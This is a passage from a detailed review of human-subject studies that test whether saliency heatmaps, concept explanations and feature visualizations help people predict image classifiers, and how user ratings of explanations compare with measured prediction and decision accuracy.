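| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient saliency | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The evidence is strongest for Grad-CAM on the huskies (p < .001), where Occlusion (p = .01) and SmoothGrad (p = .034) also beat the baseline. On the leaves, plain gradient saliency (p = .004), SmoothGrad (p = .007) and Integrated Gradients (p = .03) beat the baseline. On the foxes, the groups did not differ significantly (F(7,233) = 1.26).

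The methods rank differently on different sets of pictures. Grad-CAM came first on the huskies and last on the foxes, while plain gradient saliency was joint last on the huskies and joint first on the leaves. Some of these changes may be due to chance. People who trained with Grad-CAM were 16.9 points more accurate than those who trained with plain gradient saliency on the huskies (standard error roughly 3.6) and 2.2 points less accurate on the leaves (standard error roughly 2.6). Grad-CAM's large advantage on the huskies was clearly absent on the leaves, but the difference on the leaves is too small to show that plain gradients are better there.

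Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method they tested because it was the only one to beat the baseline significantly on both the huskies and the leaves. That ranking depends heavily on the significance threshold. Averaged over those two sets, people trained with Grad-CAM predicted 82.5 percent of the outputs correctly, while people trained with SmoothGrad predicted 79.5 percent.

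The time people took did not reliably indicate how useful an explanation was. On the leaves, the SmoothGrad group was the most accurate but also the slowest, averaging 269 seconds, while the Grad-CAM group was the fastest, averaging 155 seconds. On the huskies, the fastest group was also the most accurate.

### Where the classifier looks and what it sees there

Colin and colleagues considered three reasons why heatmaps might have failed on the foxes. The first was that the maps were unfaithful to the classifier, but automatic metrics of faithfulness did not predict Utility. The second was that the maps were too complicated. They estimated each map's complexity from how well it compresses as a JPEG, and found that simpler maps were more useful on the huskies. But the fox maps were no more complicated than the others.

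They favour a third reason, which is that a heatmap shows which parts of an image the classifier uses but not which features of those parts matter. If a map highlights the ground behind a husky, people can see that the ground is snowy in one picture and grassy in another, but if it highlights a fox's ear, they still have to work out whether the classifier responds to the ear's shape, size or colour. When the highlighted parts of the two classes look almost the same, knowing where to look may not help.

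To test this idea, they cut out the patches of the pictures that each attribution method scored as most important. They then measured how similar the patches from the two classes were using LPIPS, which Klindt and colleagues also used for their simulated participants. LPIPS measures distance, so the similarity score is 1 minus LPIPS. The table below shows the range of these scores, and its last column gives the correlation between similarity and Utility, calculated from the published scores.

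| Pictures | Similarity of highlighted patches | Correlation with Utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huskies and wolves (6 methods) | 0.241 to 0.309 | −0.97 |
| Leaves (6 methods) | 0.277 to 0.440 | −0.62 |
| Foxes (6 methods) | 0.378 to 0.410 | −0.31 |
| All 18 combinations | 0.241 to 0.440 | −0.75 |

Overall, explanations were less useful when the highlighted patches looked more alike, as the researchers expected. But 18 combinations give much less evidence than 18 independent tests would. Much of the overall correlation comes from differences between the three sets of pictures, which also differ in other ways. The correlation for the leaves drops to about zero without Gradient × Input.

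Integrated Gradients significantly improved people's predictions on the leaves, even though its similarity score there was 0.411, slightly higher than any method's score on the foxes. This is a counterexample to Colin and colleagues' suggestion that heatmaps may stop being useful once similarity passes a certain threshold.

Another weakness is that the researchers looked for this explanation after they knew the results. A stronger test would be to choose a dozen pairs of classes in advance, from very different to nearly identical, and check whether heatmaps help less as the classes get more similar.

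Shen and Huang's second experiment only partly fits the theory. Heatmaps lowered accuracy by 18 points for lookalike classes, as the theory would suggest, but they lowered it just as much when the classifier had relied on the background, which is when knowing where to look should help most.

### Coarse and fine features

In an appendix, Colin and colleagues explain the changing order of the methods differently, saying that a heatmap works best when it is about as coarse as the features the classifier uses. The husky classifier uses the background, which covers a large area. Gradients can change abruptly from pixel to pixel, so a plain gradient map breaks this area into scattered specks, and people can't easily tell whether the classifier uses the whole background or many small details. SmoothGrad, which averages out much of this noise, did better.

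The leaf classifier seems to rely on the leaf's veins or edge. These features are thin, so a plain gradient map doesn't look noisy. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, and the square that Occlusion moves across the picture was a tenth of the picture's size, so both methods tend to highlight a broad region around a vein rather than the vein itself.

The researchers add that people seemed to need more time to learn from the coarse maps of the leaves. Occlusion fits this description, since accuracy rose from 78.8 percent in the first session to 86.1 percent in the second. Grad-CAM doesn't, because after only five training pictures people in that group correctly predicted 81.9 percent of the outputs, 11.8 points more than the baseline group and almost as many as the plain gradient group.

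This theory is meant to explain why one method beats another on the same pictures, and it can't easily account for the fox results. If the fox classifier uses fine details, plain gradients should have helped, but they made no difference. If it uses something coarse, Grad-CAM should have helped.

Both theories fit the husky data. A speckled map places some of its highest scores on the animal, and patches of husky fur look much like patches of wolf fur. Grad-CAM's highest scores are more likely to fall on snow and grass, which look very different. The correlation of −0.97 could therefore mean that people benefit when highlighted patches are distinct, or that Grad-CAM highlighted the background more clearly. Synthetic pictures like those of Sixt and colleagues could help distinguish the two theories, because a researcher could vary the size of the feature the classifier uses without changing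 how distinct the classes look.

### Explanations that also show what the classifier sees

If heatmaps fail because they don't show what the classifier sees, adding that information should help. *CRAFT* tested this with the same procedure and pictures. Its method, also called CRAFT, looks for concepts in four steps:

1. It collects pictures to which the classifier gave a particular label, such as "wolf", whether or not the label was right, and cuts them into crops.
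2. It records how strongly each crop activates the units in one layer of the network, and breaks these activations down into a small number of recurring patterns, the concepts.
3. It estimates how much each concept matters to the output.
4. For a given picture, it draws a separate heatmap for each concept.

The second step uses non-negative matrix factorization. If $A$ is the table of activations, with a row for each crop and a column for each unit, the method looks for two smaller tables, $U$ and $W$, whose product comes as close as possible to $A$:

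$$(U, W) = \operatorname{argmin}_{U \ge 0,\ W \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - UW^{\mathsf T} \rVert_F^2$$

Each column of $W$ describes one concept as a pattern of activation, and $U$ records how much of each concept is in each crop. No entry can be negative, so concepts can only be added together to make up a crop. People see the crops that contain the most of a concept and have to work out for themselves what those crops have in common.

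For the third step, CRAFT randomly varies the amounts of the concepts and records the classifier's output $Y$. The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index,

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid \text{all concepts except } i)\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

The numerator is the average variation in the output when every other concept stays fixed. A concept that the classifier doesn't use has an index close to zero.

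The researchers illustrate the method with a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a classifier labeled "shovel". An ordinary heatmap marks regions of the picture, while CRAFT connected the output to two concepts that the researchers call "dirt" and "ski pants". Both are common in photographs of shovels, and ski pants appear because people often wear them to clear snow. The classifier apparently mistook the spacesuit for ski pants.

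The experiment compared the full method with a version that showed the concepts without heatmaps. It also tested ACE, an earlier method that finds concepts by cutting pictures into segments and grouping the similar ones. The table gives average accuracy over the three sessions.

| Explanation during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (baseline) | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
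| Grad-CAM heatmaps | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| ACE concepts | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT concepts only | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT concepts and heatmaps | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

The husky results support the distinction between "where" and "what". CRAFT's concepts alone helped about as much as Grad-CAM's heatmaps, and people who saw the concepts and their locations predicted nearly every output. On the leaves, the full CRAFT method was only 1.1 points ahead of SmoothGrad, which is too little to rank one above the other.

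The foxes are a harder test of the theory, because Colin and colleagues developed it to explain this failure. All three groups that saw concepts did worse than the baseline group, and the full version of CRAFT had a Utility of only 0.87. The theory may be wrong about the foxes. Or CRAFT may not supply the missing information in this case, since crops of red fox ears may look just like crops of kit fox ears. People would then know that ears matter but not what about them matters.

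These comparisons involve people recruited at different times. The baseline accuracies in *CRAFT* match those of Colin and colleagues in all nine sessions, so the researchers apparently reused the earlier baseline groups. Differences between participants are unlikely to explain a 33-point gain on the huskies, but they could explain some of the apparent harm on the foxes. The abstract describes the improvement on two of the three sets as significant, but the main text gives no significance tests for these scores.

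In his thesis, Fel concludes that heatmaps can reveal biases in simple settings but are ineffective in complex ones. As remedies, he considers giving people more information about what the classifier detects, as CRAFT does, and changing the classifier, for example by training it to rely on the same parts of a picture as people do. The fox results give some reason to take the second remedy seriously. If a classifier separates two species by a combination of details that people can't perceive or describe, there may be no better explanation of that classifier.

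*ConEx* (2026) also tested whether people could recognize concepts, but didn't ask them to predict anything. Its 58 participants saw a picture with one concept highlighted and tried to match it to one of five sets of example images, all from the same class. They could choose up to three sets or none. They also described the concepts in a few words, so that the researchers could measure whether different people gave similar descriptions. People need to recognize a concept before they can use it, but they could match every concept correctly without knowing which class the classifier would output.

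### Predicting a single unit inside the network

In other experiments, people predict how strongly a picture will activate one unit inside the network, instead of which class the classifier will output. A common way to explain a unit is feature visualization, in which a program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to activate the unit more strongly. The resulting image may show, for instance, a texture or a shape like a dog's eye.

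Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared synthetic images with ordinary photographs that also activate the unit strongly. The task was like the one Klindt and colleagues simulated. Participants used these reference images to choose which of two new photographs also activates the unit strongly. To make the task as easy as possible, the researchers took one new photograph from those in the collection that activate the unit most and the other from those that activate it least.

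In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82 percent of the time with synthetic images and 92 percent with photographs. Their accuracy was close to 50 percent without either. When they answered correctly, they were 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment with 23 people confirmed the advantage of photographs and found no significant difference between experts and lay people. With just one reference image on the screen, accuracy fell to 65 percent for synthetic images and 73 percent for photographs.

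People can do well on this task by choosing the photograph that looks most like the references, without knowing which part of it activates the unit. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) removed this shortcut by showing people two copies of the same photograph, each with a square covering a different part. One square reduced the unit's activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

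Photographs no longer had an advantage over synthetic images. Accuracy was about 68 percent with synthetic images, between 66 and 67 percent with photographs and other kinds of reference images, and 60 percent with no references. The researchers spread the 50 crowd workers in each condition over ten sets of pictures, so the result depends less on a few pictures than if everyone had seen the same ones. People without references may have beaten chance by choosing the copy in which the main object was still visible, one of several simple strategies that Zimmermann and colleagues considered.

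The drop in benefit from 30 or 40 points to about 8 shows how much the choice of test pictures matters. Photographs made it much easier for people to recognize similar pictures, but people learned little from them about which part of a picture the unit responded to. A forward-prediction experiment that used only typical huskies and wolves would have the same problem.

Reference images stayed on the screen during both tests, but they couldn't reveal the answer because they don't depend on the new pictures. The results are harder to apply to whole classifiers, because a class score depends on many units. Someone who can predict one unit perfectly may still be unable to predict whether the classifier will output "husky" or "wolf".

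### Results across 68 studies

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies of how heatmaps affect people's performance on tasks with images. Of the 47 that compared heatmaps with no explanation, 26 found a benefit in at least one condition or measure, 33 found no effect in at least one, and 14 found that heatmaps worsened performance in at least one. Müller warns against overinterpreting these counts, because a study with a large overall benefit and one small harm adds equally to both totals. Only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of performance, and a study too small to detect a benefit still counts as finding no effect.

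Heatmaps helped people more often in tasks about the AI, such as predicting its output or finding its biases, than in tasks about the image, such as naming a bird or finding a tumour. People usually had the AI's help in the image tasks, but adding heatmaps rarely improved their answers, even for medical experts. The few studies that found a benefit in ordinary classification compared heatmaps with chance rather than with the AI's output alone.

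The most consistent evidence was that heatmaps help people find biases, as in the husky experiment. In two studies, for example, people who saw heatmaps were less likely to recommend a biased classifier for sale and more likely to recommend one that worked normally. By contrast, no study found that heatmaps consistently helped people predict a classifier's output, and several found that the effect depended on the method, the pictures or whether the classifier was right.

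Müller's review doesn't independently confirm Colin and colleagues' findings, because it includes their experiments and those in *CRAFT*. Müller cites only these two papers, which used the same leaf images, for the conclusion that heatmaps help people understand how an AI correctly separates very similar classes. The conclusion that heatmaps don't help people understand misclassifications is based on the same two papers, which also shared fox images, and on Shen and Huang's study. The conclusion about biases has broader support, including interviews with professional developers.

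Two studies of category learning are consistent with the leaf results. They used heatmaps to teach people to tell similar categories apart, and the heatmaps improved people's accuracy on a later test. Participants had to identify the image's category rather than predict a classifier's output, but the task closely resembles the leaf experiment, in which people may have learned to recognize the plant families as well as patterns in the classifier's predictions.

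The effect of heatmaps also depended on whether the AI was right. In tasks about the AI, they usually helped only when its output was wrong, and sometimes did harm when it was right, as the explanations did in Yang and colleagues' experiment. In tasks about the image, heatmaps helped only when the AI was right. The abstract of the journal version, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), no longer describes this reversal and more generally describes the AI's accuracy as a strong influence on the results.

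The review also offers some support for adding concepts to heatmaps. Müller reports that heatmaps with concepts were more helpful than ordinary heatmaps in all six publications that compared them. The fox results in *CRAFT*, one of the six, are an exception. People who trained with concepts and heatmaps correctly predicted 52.2 percent of the fox classifier's outputs, compared with 60.0 percent for people who trained with plain gradient saliency maps.

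## Prediction scores compared with ratings of explanations

Many researchers evaluate explanations by asking people to rate them, which takes less time than collecting predictions. Studies that collected both ratings and test scores have found only weak links between them, and sometimes none, even though it seems reasonable to expect people to learn more from an explanation they find clear.

### What a rating asks

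Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) developed the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a widely used questionnaire, in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. They define satisfaction as the degree to which people feel that they understand the system. The questionnaire records only how strongly participants agree with eight statements, although researchers could test most of these statements directly.

| What the participant agrees with | How a researcher could test it |
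| --- | --- |
| I understand how the system works | Ask them to predict its outputs or state its rule |
| The explanation is satisfying | Only the participant can say |
| It has enough detail | See whether more detail improves their predictions |
| It seems complete | Compare it with the features the system really uses |
| It tells me how to use the system | Watch them use it |
| It is useful for my goals | Measure how well they reach those goals with and without it |
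| It shows me how accurate the system is | Ask them to estimate its accuracy |
| It lets me judge when to trust the system | Show them right and wrong outputs and see which they accept |

Researchers still use the full scale. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), every participant rated all eight statements. *Features of Explainability* (2022) combined it with a separate trust scale. One statement on the trust scale is that the system's outputs "are very predictable", which a forward-prediction experiment tests directly.

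Other questionnaires measure enjoyment separately from perceived understanding. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), participants rated one statement about whether they enjoyed the AI agent and another about whether its explanations helped them understand. The second rating is closer to what prediction scores measure, but it is still the participant's own opinion.

Hoffman and colleagues chose their statements by asking 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers how essential each one was. Hoffman's team dropped a ninth statement, about irrelevant details, because many respondents found it confusing. Answers to the statements were consistent with each other (Cronbach's alpha 0.86, where 1 is the maximum). Eight volunteers then rated good and deliberately bad explanations of things like cruise control. They rated the good ones higher on average, but the difference narrowly missed the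 usual threshold for significance (p < .08).

Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the satisfaction scale is valid, whereas Baer and colleagues say that nobody has validated it psychometrically. The checks suggest that the scale's statements measure something coherent, but they don't test whether satisfied people can do more with the system. Hoffman and colleagues treat that as a hypothesis. In their model, satisfying explanations help people build a good mental model, which improves their performance. *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) lists satisfaction, mental models and performance as separate things to assess.

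### Heatmaps that look right

A heatmap that highlights the object looks right whether or not the classifier used the object. People who rate a heatmap for the biased husky classifier may judge it by how they recognize a husky themselves. They may therefore approve of a misleading map that highlights the face and reject a correct one that highlights the snow.

Confidence ratings don't reliably show whether people have understood a classifier from an explanation. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reports an experiment in which 50 people looked at Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps and judged whether a classifier relied more on the picture or on a caption written across it. They were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

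Some researchers now use human judgements as a target for new methods. Kazmierczak and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, collected people's judgements of heatmaps and concept-based explanations, then built an automatic score that predicts which explanations people prefer. Researchers can use such a score to compare explanations without collecting new judgements. However, if people prefer maps that fall on the object, the score will rate those maps higher even when the classifier relies on snow.

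### Ratings when the heatmap misses its target

Baer and colleagues compared ratings with predictions in their experiment with graphs, where participants couldn't rate a heatmap by whether it fell on a familiar object.

Each graph was a line that varied randomly. The researchers added a peak to the graphs in Class A and a valley to those in Class B. This feature covered 15 percent of the line and could appear anywhere along it. The random part of the line had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the heatmap to find the one that mattered. They still had to work out that a peak meant Class A and a valley meant Class B.

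The heatmaps overlapped with this feature by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent, depending on the group, and stayed on the screen during the test. Average prediction accuracy was 69.0 percent at full overlap, 62.5 percent at 85 percent overlap, 54.4 percent at 70 and 52.5 percent at 55. Compared with full overlap, accuracy was 14.6 points lower at 70 percent overlap (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 22.2) and 16.5 points lower at 55 percent (9.0 to 24.0). During training, average accuracy rose clearly above chance by the seventh trial in the full-overlap group but never did in the other groups.

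After the test, participants rated five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. With full overlap, 59 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. The share fell to 40 percent at 70 percent overlap and 37 percent (about 18 of 48 people) at 55 percent overlap. Yet none of these people scored above 75 percent on the test, and the 55 percent overlap group as a whole barely beat guessing.

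The ratings were of some use for comparing the groups, since people with better heatmaps reported more understanding. But the ratings fell much less sharply than the prediction scores. The full-overlap group predicted 19.0 points above chance, and the 55 percent group only 2.5 points above. The share of people who said they understood was still nearly two-thirds as large in the 55 percent group as in the full-overlap group.

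The ratings were less informative about individuals. Averaged over the four groups, ratings of each statement correlated only weakly with prediction accuracy, at .24 or less. The ratings correlated more strongly with each other, at .65 to .83. For example, people who found the heatmaps complete also tended to say that they understood the AI. Hase and Bansal found a similarly weak relationship between ratings and performance with text and census records.

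The correlations were stronger with fully correct heatmaps, ranging from .28 to .43. They mostly fell towards zero in the other groups, though helpfulness ratings still correlated with accuracy at .25 in the group with 85 percent overlap and .22 in the group with 55 percent. Baer and colleagues attribute these two exceptions to sampling variability.

Part of this drop was unavoidable. In the two groups with the least accurate heatmaps, luck accounts for roughly 70 to 80 percent of the variance in scores, and a questionnaire can't predict luck. The group with 85 percent overlap is more informative, because luck explains only about a third of the variance and some people predicted very well. Even in that group, most of the correlations were close to zero.

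With about 50 people in each group, the correlations are uncertain. A correlation of .43 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly .18 to .63, and the interval for .28 extends almost to zero. The researchers also split the full-overlap group at a score of 80 percent. Ratings correlated with accuracy at .21 to .33 among the 23 people who scored at least 80 percent, and at −.15 to .10 among the other 28. Baer and colleagues suggest that ratings may be least informative about people who have failed to understand. This is plausible, but a correlation of .33 among 23 people doesn't differ significantly from zero, and splitting a group by its scores distorts the correlations within each subgroup.

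The experiment had no images, no real classifier and no group without an explanation. With photographs, the gap between ratings and predictions could be wider, because people can rate a heatmap highly just because it highlights the object. The gap could also be narrower if people find it easier to tell whether they have understood a rule about snow than one about wiggly lines. Because every group saw an explanation, the experiment can't show how many people would have claimed to understand the AI after seeing only graphs and outputs.

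### Ratings, tasks and automatic metrics for the same heatmaps

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation, using real heatmaps of photographs and a standard network trained on ImageNet. Each participant saw only one type of heatmap. The participants were graduates in information or communication technology, and about half had no experience with heatmaps. The sample size is 166 in the abstract and 168 in the methods section.

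Participants worked through 12 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. For each class, they studied three pictures with heatmaps and estimated what percentage of pictures in that class the classifier would get right. They then predicted which of six more pictures it would classify correctly. This task is close to forward prediction, except that participants who expected an error didn't have to say which wrong class the classifier would choose. At the end, they completed the eight-item satisfaction scale and rated how much they trusted the heatmaps and the classifier.

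The researchers also scored the heatmaps with seven automatic metrics. One of these, deletion, measures how far the classifier's confidence falls when the pixels that a map marks as most important are blacked out. Others measured how concentrated the map was, how much it changed when the picture was altered slightly, and how much of it fell on the object.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
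| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the heatmaps, out of 5 | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Trust in the classifier, out of 5 | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Average error when estimating accuracy, in points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Metrics on which the method came first | 2 | 4 | 1 |

None of the differences in ratings was significant. On the tasks, people with Grad-CAM estimated the classifier's accuracy significantly better than people with LIME or guided backpropagation. They also made significantly fewer wrong predictions than the LIME group, but not significantly fewer than the guided backpropagation group. Guided backpropagation came first on most of the metrics. Before collecting data, Kares and colleagues had expected it to do best on both the ratings and the tasks, but it did not do best on either.

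The paper concludes that the three kinds of evaluation disagree. This overstates the disagreement for satisfaction, because the satisfaction scores ranked the methods in the same order as the two tasks did, though the differences in satisfaction were too small to distinguish from chance. A fairer reading is that the tasks detected a small advantage for Grad-CAM, of two or three percentage points in the rate of wrong predictions, and the ratings did not. The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether any of the maps helped.

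Part of Grad-CAM's advantage may come from how the researchers displayed the maps. They laid the Grad-CAM maps over a clearly visible photograph, but the photograph was faint behind the LIME maps and absent behind the guided backpropagation maps, although everyone also saw the original picture above the map. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) argues that user studies are good for judging how an explanation is presented, while the algorithm behind it needs separate and mainly automatic checks. Ratings and predictions both depend on the presentation as well as the algorithm, unless the researcher displays every map in the same way.

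Kares and colleagues contrast their ratings with those in an earlier study by Khadivpour and colleagues, where people preferred Grad-CAM to LIME but predicted about equally well with both. The earlier study had only 20 participants, who made five predictions in each condition. They ranked the methods, whereas each participant in the study by Kares and colleagues answered eight questions about a single method. Ranking may bring out preferences that don't appear when each group sees only one method's maps and has nothing to compare them with.

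The automatic metrics could not replace the tasks either. For each type of map, Kares and colleagues tested whether each metric was related to how well people estimated the classifier's accuracy. Twelve of the 21 relationships were significant, but seven of those ran opposite to what the researchers expected. For example, people with Grad-CAM or LIME made better estimates when the maps were less stable. Even the significant results are doubtful, because the analysis allowed for differences between people but not between the 12 classes. If one class was easy to judge and also had unstable maps, the analysis would count that coincidence again for every participant.

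### What ratings measure that predictions miss

Ratings give some indication of whether people will accept an explanation. Participants in an experiment have to look at it, but a doctor who finds heatmaps confusing can ignore them or switch them off. An explanation that nobody wants to use won't help anyone, even if it helped participants make excellent predictions in a test.

Ratings can also measure effort. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), 183 people predicted the decisions of a simulated AI about 24 pictures of food. The AI decided whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. Participants knew the true fat content and saw an explanation for each picture. For half of the pictures, the explanation showed four plates that the AI had classed as similar. For the other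 half, it listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognized.

People predicted 64 percent of the decisions correctly with either explanation. They nevertheless rated the ingredient lists as more mentally demanding, and 61 percent said that the lists required more thinking than the similar plates. Prediction accuracy alone would have suggested that the two explanations were equally good. (It would also have hidden how badly people did, since the AI was right about 75 percent of the pictures and simply giving the true answer each time would have scored 75 percent.)

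Researchers can use ratings to ask people directly how much effort an explanation takes. Response times could also reveal effort, but people may take longer because they are interested or confused. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes a study in which people became less satisfied as explanations grew more complex. If two explanations support equally good predictions, a developer would have reason to pick the one that people find less tiring.

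Ratings are also easier to collect than prediction scores. Participants can answer eight statements in a minute or two, and the researcher doesn't need to hold out pictures, balance right and wrong outputs, or guard against leakage. A developer can use ratings to find confusing colours or unclear instructions before running a prediction experiment.

However, high approval is a poor goal in itself. In an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, cited by Buçinca and colleagues, people were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when a misleading explanation hid the bias as when a truthful one revealed it. A good explanation should sometimes lower people's trust, as Ribeiro and colleagues' heatmaps did when they showed students that the husky classifier was relying on snow.

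### Predicting well without knowing the rule

Prediction accuracy has its own blind spots. Baer and colleagues and Kares and colleagues both draw on an account of understanding as a set of abilities that people can demonstrate. The account has six groups of abilities, which the husky classifier can illustrate:

- **Recognizing:** knowing that "wolf" is the classifier's output and that bright areas of the heatmap mark important regions.
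- **Assessing:** noticing that "wolf" is the wrong output for a picture of a husky.
- **Predicting:** expecting the output "wolf" for the next husky on snow.
- **Intervening:** changing the output, for example by replacing the snow with grass.
- **Explaining:** saying that the classifier relies on the background.
- **Designing:** building a classifier that doesn't have this fault.

Some of these abilities are usually harder to acquire than others, though this depends on the situation. A person can sometimes predict an output without knowing what causes it. The ability a person needs depends on their task. A user who only decides whether to accept an output needs to assess it, while a developer repairing the classifier needs to explain the fault.

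Baer and colleagues tested two of these abilities in the same people. After the predictions, they asked participants to describe the pattern the AI used. Two researchers independently checked whether each answer mentioned local peaks or valleys. They agreed on 173 of the 200 answers and settled the rest by discussion.

| Overlap of heatmap and feature | Named the true pattern | Named another pattern | Named no pattern in the graph |
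| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 14 | 31 | 6 |
| 85% | 17 | 25 | 9 |
| 70% | 4 | 37 | 9 |
| 55% | 2 | 33 | 13 |

In the group with fully correct heatmaps, 23 people correctly predicted at least 80 percent of the outputs. Only 12 of them named the true pattern. Nine named something else, such as the overall trend of the line, and two named nothing. Guessers almost never score that high, so luck can't explain these scores.

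These people may have learned to match the highlighted shape with examples they remembered, as in Nosofsky's exemplar model, without forming a rule. They may also have known more than they could put into words, since shapes in an abstract graph are hard to describe and the researchers had only a short answer to judge. The result shows that people can predict well without giving a good explanation, but 11 out of 23 probably overestimates how many good predictors had the wrong idea. The share could be lower for a rule about snow, which has an ordinary name.

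When the heatmaps were correct, most people who could explain the rule could also use it. Of the 14 who named the true pattern, 12 predicted at least 80 percent of the outputs. With 85 percent overlap, only 8 of the 17 who named it reached that score. Some of the other nine may have mentioned peaks without understanding the rule. Others may have known the rule but struggled to apply it because the heatmap covered part of the wrong peak or valley.

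Another 23 people across the four groups wrote only about the heatmap, for example that the AI focused on the "hot areas", and didn't mention the line underneath. They had noticed which area the AI used but not which feature in that area mattered. People can easily make the same mistake with a heatmap on a photograph. Asking participants to state the rule after the last prediction takes little time and can reveal this mistake, but only an experimenter who knows the classifier's true rule can mark the answers.

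### Prediction tasks and real decisions

In practice, people usually see the AI's output and have to decide whether to follow it. Buçinca and colleagues tested whether results from their prediction task could forecast how well the same explanations would support such decisions. In a second experiment, 102 people judged the fat content of the food in the same 24 pictures themselves. Eighteen people had no help, 19 saw the AI's recommendations, and 65 saw the recommendations with explanations. For each person in the last group, the explanations showed similar plates for half of the pictures and listed ingredients for the other half.

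| | Similar plates | Ingredient lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy in the prediction task | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by people in the prediction task | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people making decisions | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed between the two tasks. Those who made decisions preferred the ingredient lists, trusted them more and mostly chose them as more helpful. But they were 15 points worse at noticing the AI's mistakes with the lists than with the other explanation (p = .01). Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with nearly the same set-up and got the same main results.

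Ratings of understanding were not a much better guide. On a five-point scale, people with explanations rated their understanding of the AI's recommendations at 3.84, and people without them at 3.67. The difference was significant but tiny, which suggests that many of Baer and colleagues' participants might have claimed to understand the AI even without a heatmap.

The evidence against the prediction task is weaker than the evidence against ratings. Prediction accuracy did not differ between the two explanations, and decision accuracy over all 24 pictures did not differ significantly either, at roughly 74 percent for the similar plates and 73 percent for the lists. But the prediction scores did not reveal the difference in decisions on the pictures that the AI got wrong. When the AI's explanations were incorrect, people in the prediction task scored 40 percent with one kind of explanation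 and 41 percent with the other. This matters because catching errors is the main reason for having a person check the AI. The study compared only two explanations, however, so it can't show how often prediction scores would lead researchers to choose the wrong one.

The study also differs from the experiments on heatmaps. The AI was simulated, the explanations were examples and lists, and participants had no separate training phase. Because the explanations stayed on the screen while participants predicted, they could answer from the explanations instead of learning how the AI behaved. The study therefore doesn't test whether what people learn in training improves their later decisions.

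Buçinca and colleagues think the two tasks gave different results because they take different amounts of effort. Predicting an AI's decision requires people to think about the AI, but they can make their own decision by accepting its recommendation. They may not bother to check an explanation if doing so is tiring. The ingredient lists took more thought, which could be why people using them accepted more of the AI's errors.

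A follow-up study fits this idea. Eleven people, most of them graduate students, made the same kind of decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the prediction task. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay attention, but eleven people from a university are too few, and too different from online workers, to confirm this.

Baer and colleagues accept that good predictions may not lead to good decisions, but they defend prediction as a minimum requirement. They consider an explanation unlikely to improve decisions in practice if it can't help people predict an AI under controlled conditions, with nothing else to rely on. This argument is convincing when people need to know how the AI generally behaves. A radiologist who has learned that a classifier fails on blurred scans can be careful with the next blurred scan, and a prediction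 test would detect that knowledge.

The argument is weaker when an explanation only has to reveal an error in a single case. One of Buçinca and colleagues' ingredient lists showed that the AI had mistaken beets for bacon. Anyone who reads this list can reject the AI's answer for that plate, even if they learn nothing about how the AI will judge the next one. A test like Colin and colleagues', which removes explanations before people predict, could score such a list as useless. Heatmaps are less likely to help in this way because they would highlight the beets without showing that the AI took them for bacon.
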